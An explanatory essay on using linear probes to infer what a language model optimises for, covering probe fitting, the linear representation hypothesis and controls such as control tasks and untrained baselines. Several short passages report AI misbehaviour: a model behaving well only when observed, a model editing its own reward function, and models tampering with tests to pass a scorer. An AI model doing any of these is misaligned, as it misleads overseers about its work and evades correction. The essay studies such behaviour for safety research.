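# Linear probes as evidence about what a model optimises for

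## What a probe reads and what it means for a model to optimise for something

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity encodes a concept, such as whether a picture contains a lion or where the exit of a maze is. The technique took its present form in 2016 as a way to study image classifiers. AI safety researchers have since used it to investigate what a model is trying to bring about, because behaviour alone is often not enough to determine this. Two systems with different goals can act identically on every test anyone has run, and observing behaviour can't distinguish a system that behaves well only when observed from one that always behaves well. If a goal is reflected in the network's internal activity, a probe might detect it. How strong this evidence is depends on what the probe measures and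 on what "optimises for" means, and the second is less clear.

### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, or vector, from the layer before, combines the numbers using weights set by training, and passes on a new vector. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate vector for each. Most of these models are transformers, in which every token has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. Image networks used the same arrangement earlier. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes the residual layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 as mapping x to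 x + r(x), so each layer keeps x and adds a correction r(x). Information that enters early can therefore reach the final layer even if no later layer uses it.

Alain and Bengio left the trained network alone and attached a small classifier to each layer. For layer k, with activation h, the probe is

f(h) = softmax(W h + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Only W and b change during fitting. The paper compares probes to thermometers, instruments that take a reading at many places without disturbing the thing they measure. With two classes, fitting a probe amounts to looking for a flat boundary in activation space that divides examples with the concept from examples without it. If such a boundary exists, the concept is linearly separable at that layer, and if the probe also predicts the concept on examples held out from fitting,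 the concept is decodable there.

A probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer, not how much information the layer holds about it. Processing cannot add information about the input. If Z depends on X only through Y, then the mutual information I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y), so a late layer holds no more information about lions than the raw pixels do. Yet on ResNet-50 the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 at the last, because the later layers put the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the picture. Information does not always become easier to read through learning. In a small network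 for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights already cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

### Four senses of "optimises for"

In one sense, "optimise for" describes the training process. A training objective is the loss or reward used to adjust the model's weights, such as a penalty for mispredicting the next token or a score for finishing a maze. This objective is defined in the training code, and the trained network need not represent it anywhere.

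An internal objective is the criterion that a trained model's own computation uses to select among actions. A thermostat has one in a very thin sense, because it switches the heating on or off by comparing the temperature with a stored setpoint. A chess engine that samples possible continuations has a richer one, the evaluation function that directs its search towards good moves. The thermostat does no search, so an internal objective does not require deliberate planning. An agent that heads for cheese in changing mazes needs the cheese's current location. That location varies between inputs, so it should also vary in the activations, where a probe might find it. A probe can't be trained to find a constant such as the thermostat's setpoint, because the label would be the same for every input.

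Economists use "optimise" in their own sense, in which a chooser optimises whatever its choices reveal that it prefers. If it chooses between pairs of options consistently enough, a single score per option can summarise its choices. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on how alignment researchers use the word "goal", points out that a utility function in standard economic theory is a summary of this kind, which represents a preference ranking with numbers. Researchers have fitted such scores to language models' choices between tasks. The scores summarise behaviour, and by themselves they do not show whether the model contains a matching quantity.

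Finally, a goal can be something that an observer attributes to a system because doing so predicts what the system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works for people and chess computers, and to some extent for thermostats. Dennett excludes lecterns because attributing to a lectern a wish to stay where it is yields no prediction that the observer did not already have.

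MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on the idea. They take a candidate utility function, construct for each attainable level of success the most random policy that achieves it, and measure how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than blind guessing does. For a single decision among n actions the score is

max over candidate policies q of E[ log q(action | observation) − log(1/n) ]

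Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score the maximum, 0.69, because the measure in its basic form depends on how strongly the cheese governs the behaviour, regardless of direction.

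In a small experiment in the same paper, the goal attributed to a policy differed from the rewarded one. MacDermott and colleagues widened the rewarded region of a grid world from one square to four and looked at policies that were optimal for each version. Measured goal-directedness towards the actual reward fell, because success had become easier and so was weaker evidence of pursuing that goal, but it stayed high when measured against the best-fitting utility function. The policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal than the rewarded one predicted their paths better.

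A goal attributed to a model need not correspond to an objective inside it. Dennett distinguishes the pattern in behaviour that the intentional stance picks out from a roughly matching pattern in the machinery that produces the behaviour. He regards the first as undoubtedly real, but treats the existence of the second as an empirical hypothesis that might be false. Anyone who probes a model for a goal is assuming that the second pattern exists.

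### Trained on a reward, pursuing something else

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against the easy inference from "training rewarded X" to "the model pursues X". The argument applies to a common family of reinforcement learning methods, in which an agent acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is computing things about rubbish and bins, and the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later come to model the button correctly, but no update has ever strengthened a computation aimed at the button, so the robot has no particular reason to press it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without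 getting the reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a model that pursues reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced creatures that mostly pursue other things. Turner's essay also argues, more importantly for probing, that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that reach goals and agents that reach red objects equally. Experimenters can therefore treat whatever always accompanied reward in training as a rival hypothesis to test.

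The scope of the argument is still disputed. *Two notions of a goal* accepts that agents seldom pursue reward itself, but holds that an agent that keeps learning still uses reward to measure success when it weighs exploring against exploiting what it already knows. By the essay's own account, this no longer applies once training stops and the weights are frozen. Turner has also shifted a little. In a follow-up essay, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he grants that language models already know the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. He still cites an Anthropic experiment that led the model Claude in stages towards editing its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. One reply to the follow-up argues that recent models do optimise for reward in a weak sense: they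 aim to "solve the task", but what counts as solving it is closer to what the scorer accepts, including tampering with tests, than to what the user meant. The training setup alone does not determine whether a model optimises for reward, the intended task or some hybrid of the two, so one has to examine the particular model.

### Whether there is anything to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that we can find goal-directedness by examining a system. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective property of the system.

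Part of their case concerns how specific a goal is. A mouse going for cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to hunger. Any goal one can state has a slightly more specific version, and telling the two apart is hard in general. Another part concerns what philosophers call multiple realisability. Different systems, or one system at different times, may implement "going for the cheese" in unrelated ways, so there may be no common internal signature to detect. They add that a goal can lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse may search for cheese while registering only that it is after something yellow.

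Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two synthetic classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The result seems to show less than that, because the classifiers had to find a code in the weights that was shared by hundreds of separately trained networks. A linear probe usually works on activations within one network, and needs only that this network use the same code from one input to the next. It is also a stretch to call separating two clusters of points a goal.

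The objection about granularity is stronger, but it has a partial answer. Internal evidence can decide between two rival attributions without fully specifying the mouse's goal. Suppose the cheese was always yellow in training, so that "seeks cheese" and "seeks yellow things" predict the same paths. If the activations separate yellow objects from others but don't separate cheese from a lemon, and altering the yellow signal sends the mouse elsewhere, then "seeks yellow things" is the better attribution. Some rivals will survive any such test. If the network never computes a difference between "cheese" and "cheese today", there may be no fact about which of the two it seeks.

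That would not trouble Dennett, whose intentional stance is the source of much of the relativism here. *Intentional Systems* (1971) did make whether something counts as an intentional system depend on the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it. But *True Believers* adds that although we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, whether it succeeds is objective, and so is any tie between two interpretations. Ties also become rarer as systems grow more complicated. The works of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate a water tank or the speed of a train. If the device also has eyes, information about geography and a fuel budget, fewer alternative readings fit its internal organisation.

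The two positions are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that goal measures can be practical tools if researchers state their modelling assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues concede that understanding a network's mechanism could reveal which variables the network is directed at, and could hold up better than behavioural scores when circumstances change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried both approaches on a language model navigating a grid. The paper compared the agent's moves with optimal ones and decoded a coarse map of the agent's and goal's positions from the model's activations. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. The paper concludes that behavioural tests need to be combined with examination of the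 model's internals.

### From decodable to pursued

A probe experiment might support any of five claims about a concept, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. The concept is decodable. Accuracy on held-out examples supports this, though even here the label can mislead. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability and the philosophy of mind, borrows the case of an internal state that responds to horses and also to cows seen at night. Correlation cannot settle whether the state means "horse", and is sometimes mistaken, or means "horse or cow at night".
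2. The concept is easily decodable, in that a simple probe finds it from few examples. The evidence is a comparison across probe sizes and amounts of data. Researchers call this property extractability.
3. The model uses the concept. Here somebody has to intervene: change the representation and see whether behaviour changes in the way the concept predicts. Better held-out accuracy is no substitute.
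4. The model uses the concept as a criterion of choice. A maze agent uses the positions of walls all the time and has no interest in reaching one. Philosophers distinguish belief-like representations, of how things are, from desire-like ones, of how they should be, and a probe can decode either. To support the stronger reading, an intervention should change which outcome the agent heads for and leave its skill at getting there intact. It should also separate seeking from avoiding, since an agent that flees cheese needs to locate it just as precisely.
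5. The model does so across situations. The evidence is the same probe direction, without refitting, doing the same work in settings that pull the supposed goal apart from its usual companions, such as a maze where the red object is no longer the goal.

The claims grow more ambitious, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A model can use a concept that a linear probe barely detects. For example, the grid-world agent in the 2026 study encoded its map non-linearly. Only the fourth claim concerns an internal objective in the sense defined above.

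### How far a positive result should move anyone

Suppose a probe finds the concept. The strength of that evidence depends on two probabilities: how often one would find the concept in models that pursue it, and how often in models that do not. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(found | pursues) / P(found | does not pursue)

Suppose, for illustration, that a concept can be decoded in 95% of models that pursue it and in 90% of models that do not. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so finding the concept in a model raises a 50% credence that the model pursues it to only about 51%, however accurate the probe is. If the second figure were 20%, the ratio would be 4.75, and the same finding would raise 50% to about 83%. It would raise 10% to about 35%, which is a substantial increase but still means the model probably does not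 pursue the concept.

The same arithmetic applies when a probe fails. In the 95-and-90 case, not finding the concept has a ratio of 5/10 and lowers a 50% probability to 33%, so a null result is much stronger evidence than a positive one. In the 95-and-20 case, it lowers the probability to about 6%. Both figures assume that a model pursuing the concept would nearly always represent it in a form that a linear probe can find. If a model can pursue the concept while representing it non-linearly, the 95% drops and the null result is weaker evidence.

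Taking more readings also does not necessarily add evidence. Two probes on neighbouring layers of a residual stream take nearly the same vector as input, so multiplying 4.75 by itself to get a ratio of about 23 would count one observation twice.

The main difficulty is estimating the second probability, that a probe would find the concept even if the model did not optimise for it. This probability will be high for anything visible in the input, which the residual stream may carry forward regardless, and for anything useful to many different goals. It should be lower for a concept that the network has to compute for itself and that only one of the candidate goals requires. The direct way to estimate it is to fit the same probe to models that we have no reason to think optimise for the concept, such as an untrained copy of the network or one trained for a different target.

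## Choosing the concept and fitting the probe

Three choices made before fitting a linear probe mostly determine what its result can mean: which concept to look for, which examples to use and where in the network to read. The fitting itself takes a few lines of code.

### The concept, its rival and the examples

A probe, like a trained agent, can learn a rival concept that always accompanies the intended one in its training data, so the experimenter has to identify the rival before fitting the probe. If a gem always lay beside the cheese in an agent's training mazes, the rival of "where the cheese is" is "where the gem is". For a coding model trained on automatic tests, the rival of "the task is solved" is "the tests pass".

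The remedy is to build examples in which the concept and its rival vary independently. The coding case needs four kinds of program: correct ones that pass, correct ones that fail because a test is wrong, incorrect ones that pass by special-casing the tests, and incorrect ones that fail. With equal numbers of each, the test result predicts correctness no better than chance, so a probe that predicts correctness with 90% accuracy can't be relying on the test result alone.

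In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth in Meta's LLaMA-2 language models and tried to rule out the main alternative, plausibility. Among statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that the largest model gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes fitted on statements together with their negations worked better on new topics than probes fitted on the plain statements. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes purely to plausibility, using non-factual text, and these did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements tend to be improbable. The statements were all uncontroversial, so the experiment still can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

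### Where to read

A 40-layer model reading a 20-token sentence produces 800 residual-stream vectors, and the simplest probe uses one of them. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice by patching. They ran the model on a true statement (Toronto is in Canada), saved its activations, then ran it on a matching false one (Chicago is in Canada) and copied in one saved vector at a time. The model's answer moved towards "true" when they copied vectors at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the last position, where the model was about to answer. They chose the second group because the first probably encodes the city and the third encodes the answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the vector at the full stop in layer 15. When they used the word before the full stop instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, with all the "China" sentences together whether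 true or false.

Many experimenters skip this step and use either the last token or an average over all tokens. The research group EleutherAI compared the two and found that averaging worked better on one collection of datasets and the last token on another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness tend to work best around the middle layers. Experimenters usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the best, which requires separate validation data because the best of many noisy scores is biased upwards. When the concept is a preference, timing also matters, because once a model has written down its choice, the choice is part of the input and a probe may just read it back.

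### Three ways to fit

The experimenter now runs the frozen model on each example and stores an activation h with its label y. For yes-or-no labels the standard method is logistic regression, which models the probability of a "yes" as

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and picks the weights w and offset b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights. Activations often have thousands of coordinates. When there are fewer training examples than coordinates, a flat boundary can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The penalty limits this overfitting, and testing the probe on held-out data shows how much remains.

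Ridge regression suits graded labels, such as the distance to a target or a fitted utility. It minimises

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

and has an exact solution. If H holds one activation per row, and both H and y have had their means subtracted, then w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy.

The difference-in-means direction needs no optimisation at all:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes, and the threshold is halfway between them. Researchers use the mean-difference probe when examples are scarce or when they want a direction for steering the model. Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as logistic regression in their larger models, and often better for changing behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifting false statements along the mean difference moved the model 77% of the way to treating them as true, compared with 13% for the logistic direction.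 At 70 billion parameters the figures were 58% and 55%, so the mean difference does not always have a large advantage.

Experimenters often standardise each coordinate to unit variance before fitting, so that the regularisation penalty treats all coordinates alike. The fitted weights then apply to the rescaled coordinates. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that experimenters must divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before using the direction on the model, or an ablation will remove a different direction from the one they scored.

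EleutherAI held out 20% of each dataset, chose the penalty by cross-validation within the other 80%, and then scored the probe on the held-out data. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 90% of the examples are negative, a probe that always predicts the negative class is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

A harder test changes the context, for instance by fitting a shape probe on red objects and testing it on blue ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive the error to expect from a difference-in-means probe whose threshold has been re-centred for the blue objects:

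error ≈ Φ( −α · ‖u‖ / 2s )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, u is the difference between the class means among blue objects, s is the spread of the blue objects along the probe, and α is the cosine of the angle between the red and blue mean differences. If ‖u‖ is twice s, the error on blue objects is 16% when the two mean differences are perfectly aligned, 31% when α is 0.5, and 50% when they are perpendicular. A probe that is highly accurate on held-out red objects can therefore do no better than guessing on blue ones.

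### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have just two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and two equally common classes follow normal distributions. The class means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and both classes have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The difference-in-means direction is (1, 0), so this probe uses only x₁ and has its threshold at 0.5. Each class mean lies half a standard deviation from the threshold, so the accuracy is Φ(0.5), about 69%.

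x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own, but it shares noise with x₁. Within a class, when x₂ is one unit above its mean, x₁ is on average 0.8 above its own, and a probe can subtract this. The class means of x₁ − 0.8x₂ are still 1 apart, but its variance is only 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. Accuracy rises to Φ(0.5/0.6), about 80%.

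No linear probe does better here. Linear discriminant analysis gives the general formula for the best direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which here equals (2.78, −2.22), a multiple of (1, −0.8). With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove for classes that share a covariance matrix.

So the better probe puts a large weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the class. Probe weights show how to read a concept but not which coordinates encode it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the network encodes the concept partly in x₂. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) raised this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest case, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder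 subtracts the second from the first, so the two weights are equal in size. A surgeon who used those weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. Multiplying a single probe's weights w by the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes taken together, converts the filter into a pattern. In the example this turns (1, −0.8) into (0.61, 0), which points along x₁ alone.

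The filter is better for flagging a concept when it appears. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends the pattern for specifying the concept itself. It reports that results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern. The argument assumes that other concepts vary independently in the examples used to find the direction. If the gem accompanies the cheese in most of those examples, the difference in means will point partly towards the gem.

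### Why a concept might be a direction

Fitting a linear probe assumes that the network stores concepts in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three claims that go by this name. The first is that a concept is a shared direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept without changing others.

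"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" connects word-pair directions to linear probes at the model's last step, where the probability of a next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), with λ(x) the vector for the text and γ(y) the vector for the word. If differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") share a direction, then the log-odds between the two words of any such pair are linear in λ(x), with weights along that direction. That direction is therefore a linear probe for gender. A probe fitted to texts could also pick up some French if the French texts were mostly about men, whereas the direction built from word pairs would not.

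The vector to add when steering generally differs from the probe's direction. Park and colleagues show that the two coincide only under a special measure of angles, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. Training does not fix the ordinary angles, because stretching the space of λ and compensating in the space of γ leaves every prediction unchanged. A small angle between a "reward" probe and a "task" probe is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the two alike.

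There are several possible reasons to expect models to encode concepts linearly. The output step is a set of dot products, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent on next-word prediction also favours linear codes. Later layers can retrieve a direction with little computation, though Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so linear codes need not exhaust the network's capacity.

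None of this guarantees that a particular concept has a linear direction. Lee and colleagues note that the proofs mostly concern the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch. Training data also seem to matter. Their survey cites a study that found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairs such as company and chief executive. They conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

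### Why a simple probe

A more flexible probe may find a concept that a linear probe would miss, but it can also compute the concept for itself. The more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about the model. At the extreme, a whole image classifier attached to raw pixels could "decode" lions from them, which would show only that the classifier works.

The standard example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers first recovered the colour of the disc on each square with non-linear probes, while linear probes were only 62–75% accurate. Linear probes reached 99% when the discs were instead labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and a non-linear probe can combine these facts in a way that a weighted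 sum cannot. The non-linear probe's success showed that the colour information was present, but the model encoded it in terms of "mine" and "yours".

A sensible compromise is to fit a linear and a non-linear probe at the same layer and compare their performance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a logistic probe for truth with a small network with 128 hidden units and a difference-in-means probe. In *Refit the Probe*, the non-linear probe gained at most about 0.75 percentage points, so the linear probe was missing very little. A large gap means either that the information is present in a form the linear probe can't read, or that the larger probe is computing the answer itself. The second possibility may not matter for a safety monitor that only needs to detect whether the information is there, but it matters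 a good deal for a claim about what the model represents. Linear probes still need controls, such as an untrained copy of the network.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months likewise. To locate the circle they fitted a linear map from the activations to two numbers per day,

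( cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7) )

with d numbering the days. They then tested it on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 has the circle too, yet got only 8 of 49 such questions right, about what guessing would give.

Engels and colleagues take this to refute only the idea that each concept has one direction. Two linear probes together can still read the circle, because it lies in a flat plane. A straight line in that plane can separate Monday from the other six days, but no straight line can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five. A probe for "Monday or Thursday" would therefore fail there, although the model represents both days clearly.

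They also suggested that the circle tracks time continuously, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by an hour or two. The model seems to represent the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. A curve or probe fitted to a handful of points will return a value for any position between them, even where the model represents nothing.

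Linear probes fail completely on some other encodings. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that encode a token's position as distance from a centre, in onion-like layers. If a concept is present when an activation is near zero and absent when it is far from zero in either direction, the two classes can have identical means, and every linear probe will do little better than chance.

A failed linear probe shows only that the experimenter found no good flat boundary at that layer and position with those examples and that label. The model may still encode the information elsewhere or non-linearly, as a grid-world agent does with its map, or it may use a variable that divides the examples differently from the label, as in Othello. There may also have been too few examples. Failure is stronger evidence that the information is missing when the same procedure succeeds on a comparable concept.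 If a linear probe can locate the cheese in every maze, but neither it nor a small non-linear probe can locate the gem at any layer with the same number of examples, the agent is probably not tracking the gem.

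## Controls that show the result is about the model

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Most of these reasons have a simple control, usually running the same procedure on a case where it should fail.

### Too many dimensions

Suppose an experimenter gives N activations random yes-or-no labels and looks for a flat boundary that separates them. There are 2^N possible labellings. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts how many of them a boundary with an adjustable offset can separate in d dimensions:

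C = 2 × [ sum over k from 0 to d of (N − 1 choose k) ]

The points have to be in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the old points can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly can put the new point in either class, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the count for N + 1 points is the count for N points plus the count for N points in one dimension fewer. Repeating this step gives the sum.

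Many language models have residual streams with 4,096 coordinates. In that many dimensions, a linear probe can separate every labelling of 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194. The share it can separate drops sharply around that halfway mark, from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400. A probe could therefore perfectly separate a few thousand training examples even if their labels were assigned by coin flips.

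Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also worked out when the training points determine the class of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it on one side and some put it on the other. For random labellings that a boundary can separate, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are twice as many examples as weights, and about half still are at three times as many. Cover didn't account for the clustering of real data by category, which makes a large difference. A boundary can separate any number of points if they form two well-separated clusters, as Reed and Marks (1999) note in *Neural Smithing*. The theorem therefore shows that a probe must be tested on new data to distinguish a real boundary from an accidental one, though it doesn't predict that the probe will fail there.

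To test the rest of the procedure, the experimenter shuffles the labels across examples, refits the probe and scores it on held-out data, where it should do no better than chance. If it does better, the procedure is leaking information from the test data. A common cause is choosing the best layer on the same data that supplies the final score. With 40 layers, 100 balanced test examples and independent errors at each layer, the best layer will reach about 61% on average even if no layer encodes anything about the labels. Repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on many shuffles shows how high a score chance alone can produce.

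Shuffling all the labels can be too weak a control, because it also destroys uninteresting regularities. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The experimenters therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

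### Memorised words and control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out data won't reveal memorisation if the same items appear in both the training and test sets. For example, a part-of-speech probe that recognises the word "the" and has memorised its tag will tag it correctly in any new sentence, whether or not the model represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on in ELMo, an early language model. For each distinct word they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

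selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on real tags. But the large non-linear probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not help. Linear probes also memorise a lot, as shown by the 71.2% accuracy on arbitrary tags.

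The linear and non-linear probes also made different errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the non-linear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself, which the linear probe is less able to do.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to decode there.

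Control tasks have drawn two good objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, whereas the real tag depends on whether "love" is a noun or a verb in the sentence. The ideal probe for the control task therefore just memorises each word's tag, and the two tasks are not obviously equally hard. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. A random tag depends only on the word, so any activation that identifies the word also contains the tag. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

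I think both objections lower the value of selectivity as a score without removing its value as a warning.

Low selectivity leaves open whether a probe's accuracy comes from what the model learned or from the probe's own training. High selectivity does not prove that it comes from what the model learned either, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on a version of ELMo whose context layers had never been trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

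In probes for goals, the item that recurs across examples is more likely to be a prompt template or a maze layout than a word. In the equivalent control, researchers assign each template or layout a single random label and measure how well the probe learns these labels.

### Untrained networks

Random layers and residual connections pass the input along, so a probe can decode a concept from a network that has learned nothing. For instance, probes on an untrained maze network predicted the cheese's location better than chance.

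In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of ELMo with untrained context layers and 96.6% on the second layer of trained ELMo. Judged by accuracy alone, training that layer seems to have made almost no difference. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained version.

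Random representations sometimes beat trained ones. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) attribute this to overfitting, which they also find in linear probes. They propose scoring a probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it gives the observed labels, averaged over all the weights it might have had before fitting. A probe that could fit almost any labels gives each possible set of labels a low probability, so it scores low. Across 28 language tasks, random representations never beat trained ones on this measure.

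The explanations the control excludes depend on which weights the experimenter randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so their comparison isolates what the context layers learned. Randomising every weight tests the whole network, but a probe may score higher on the trained model simply because that model has learned to recognise objects or grammar. For a claim about goals, a network trained for just as long towards a different target is a better comparison, since it has the general skills without the supposed goal.

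### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty by treating probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have the fitted probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

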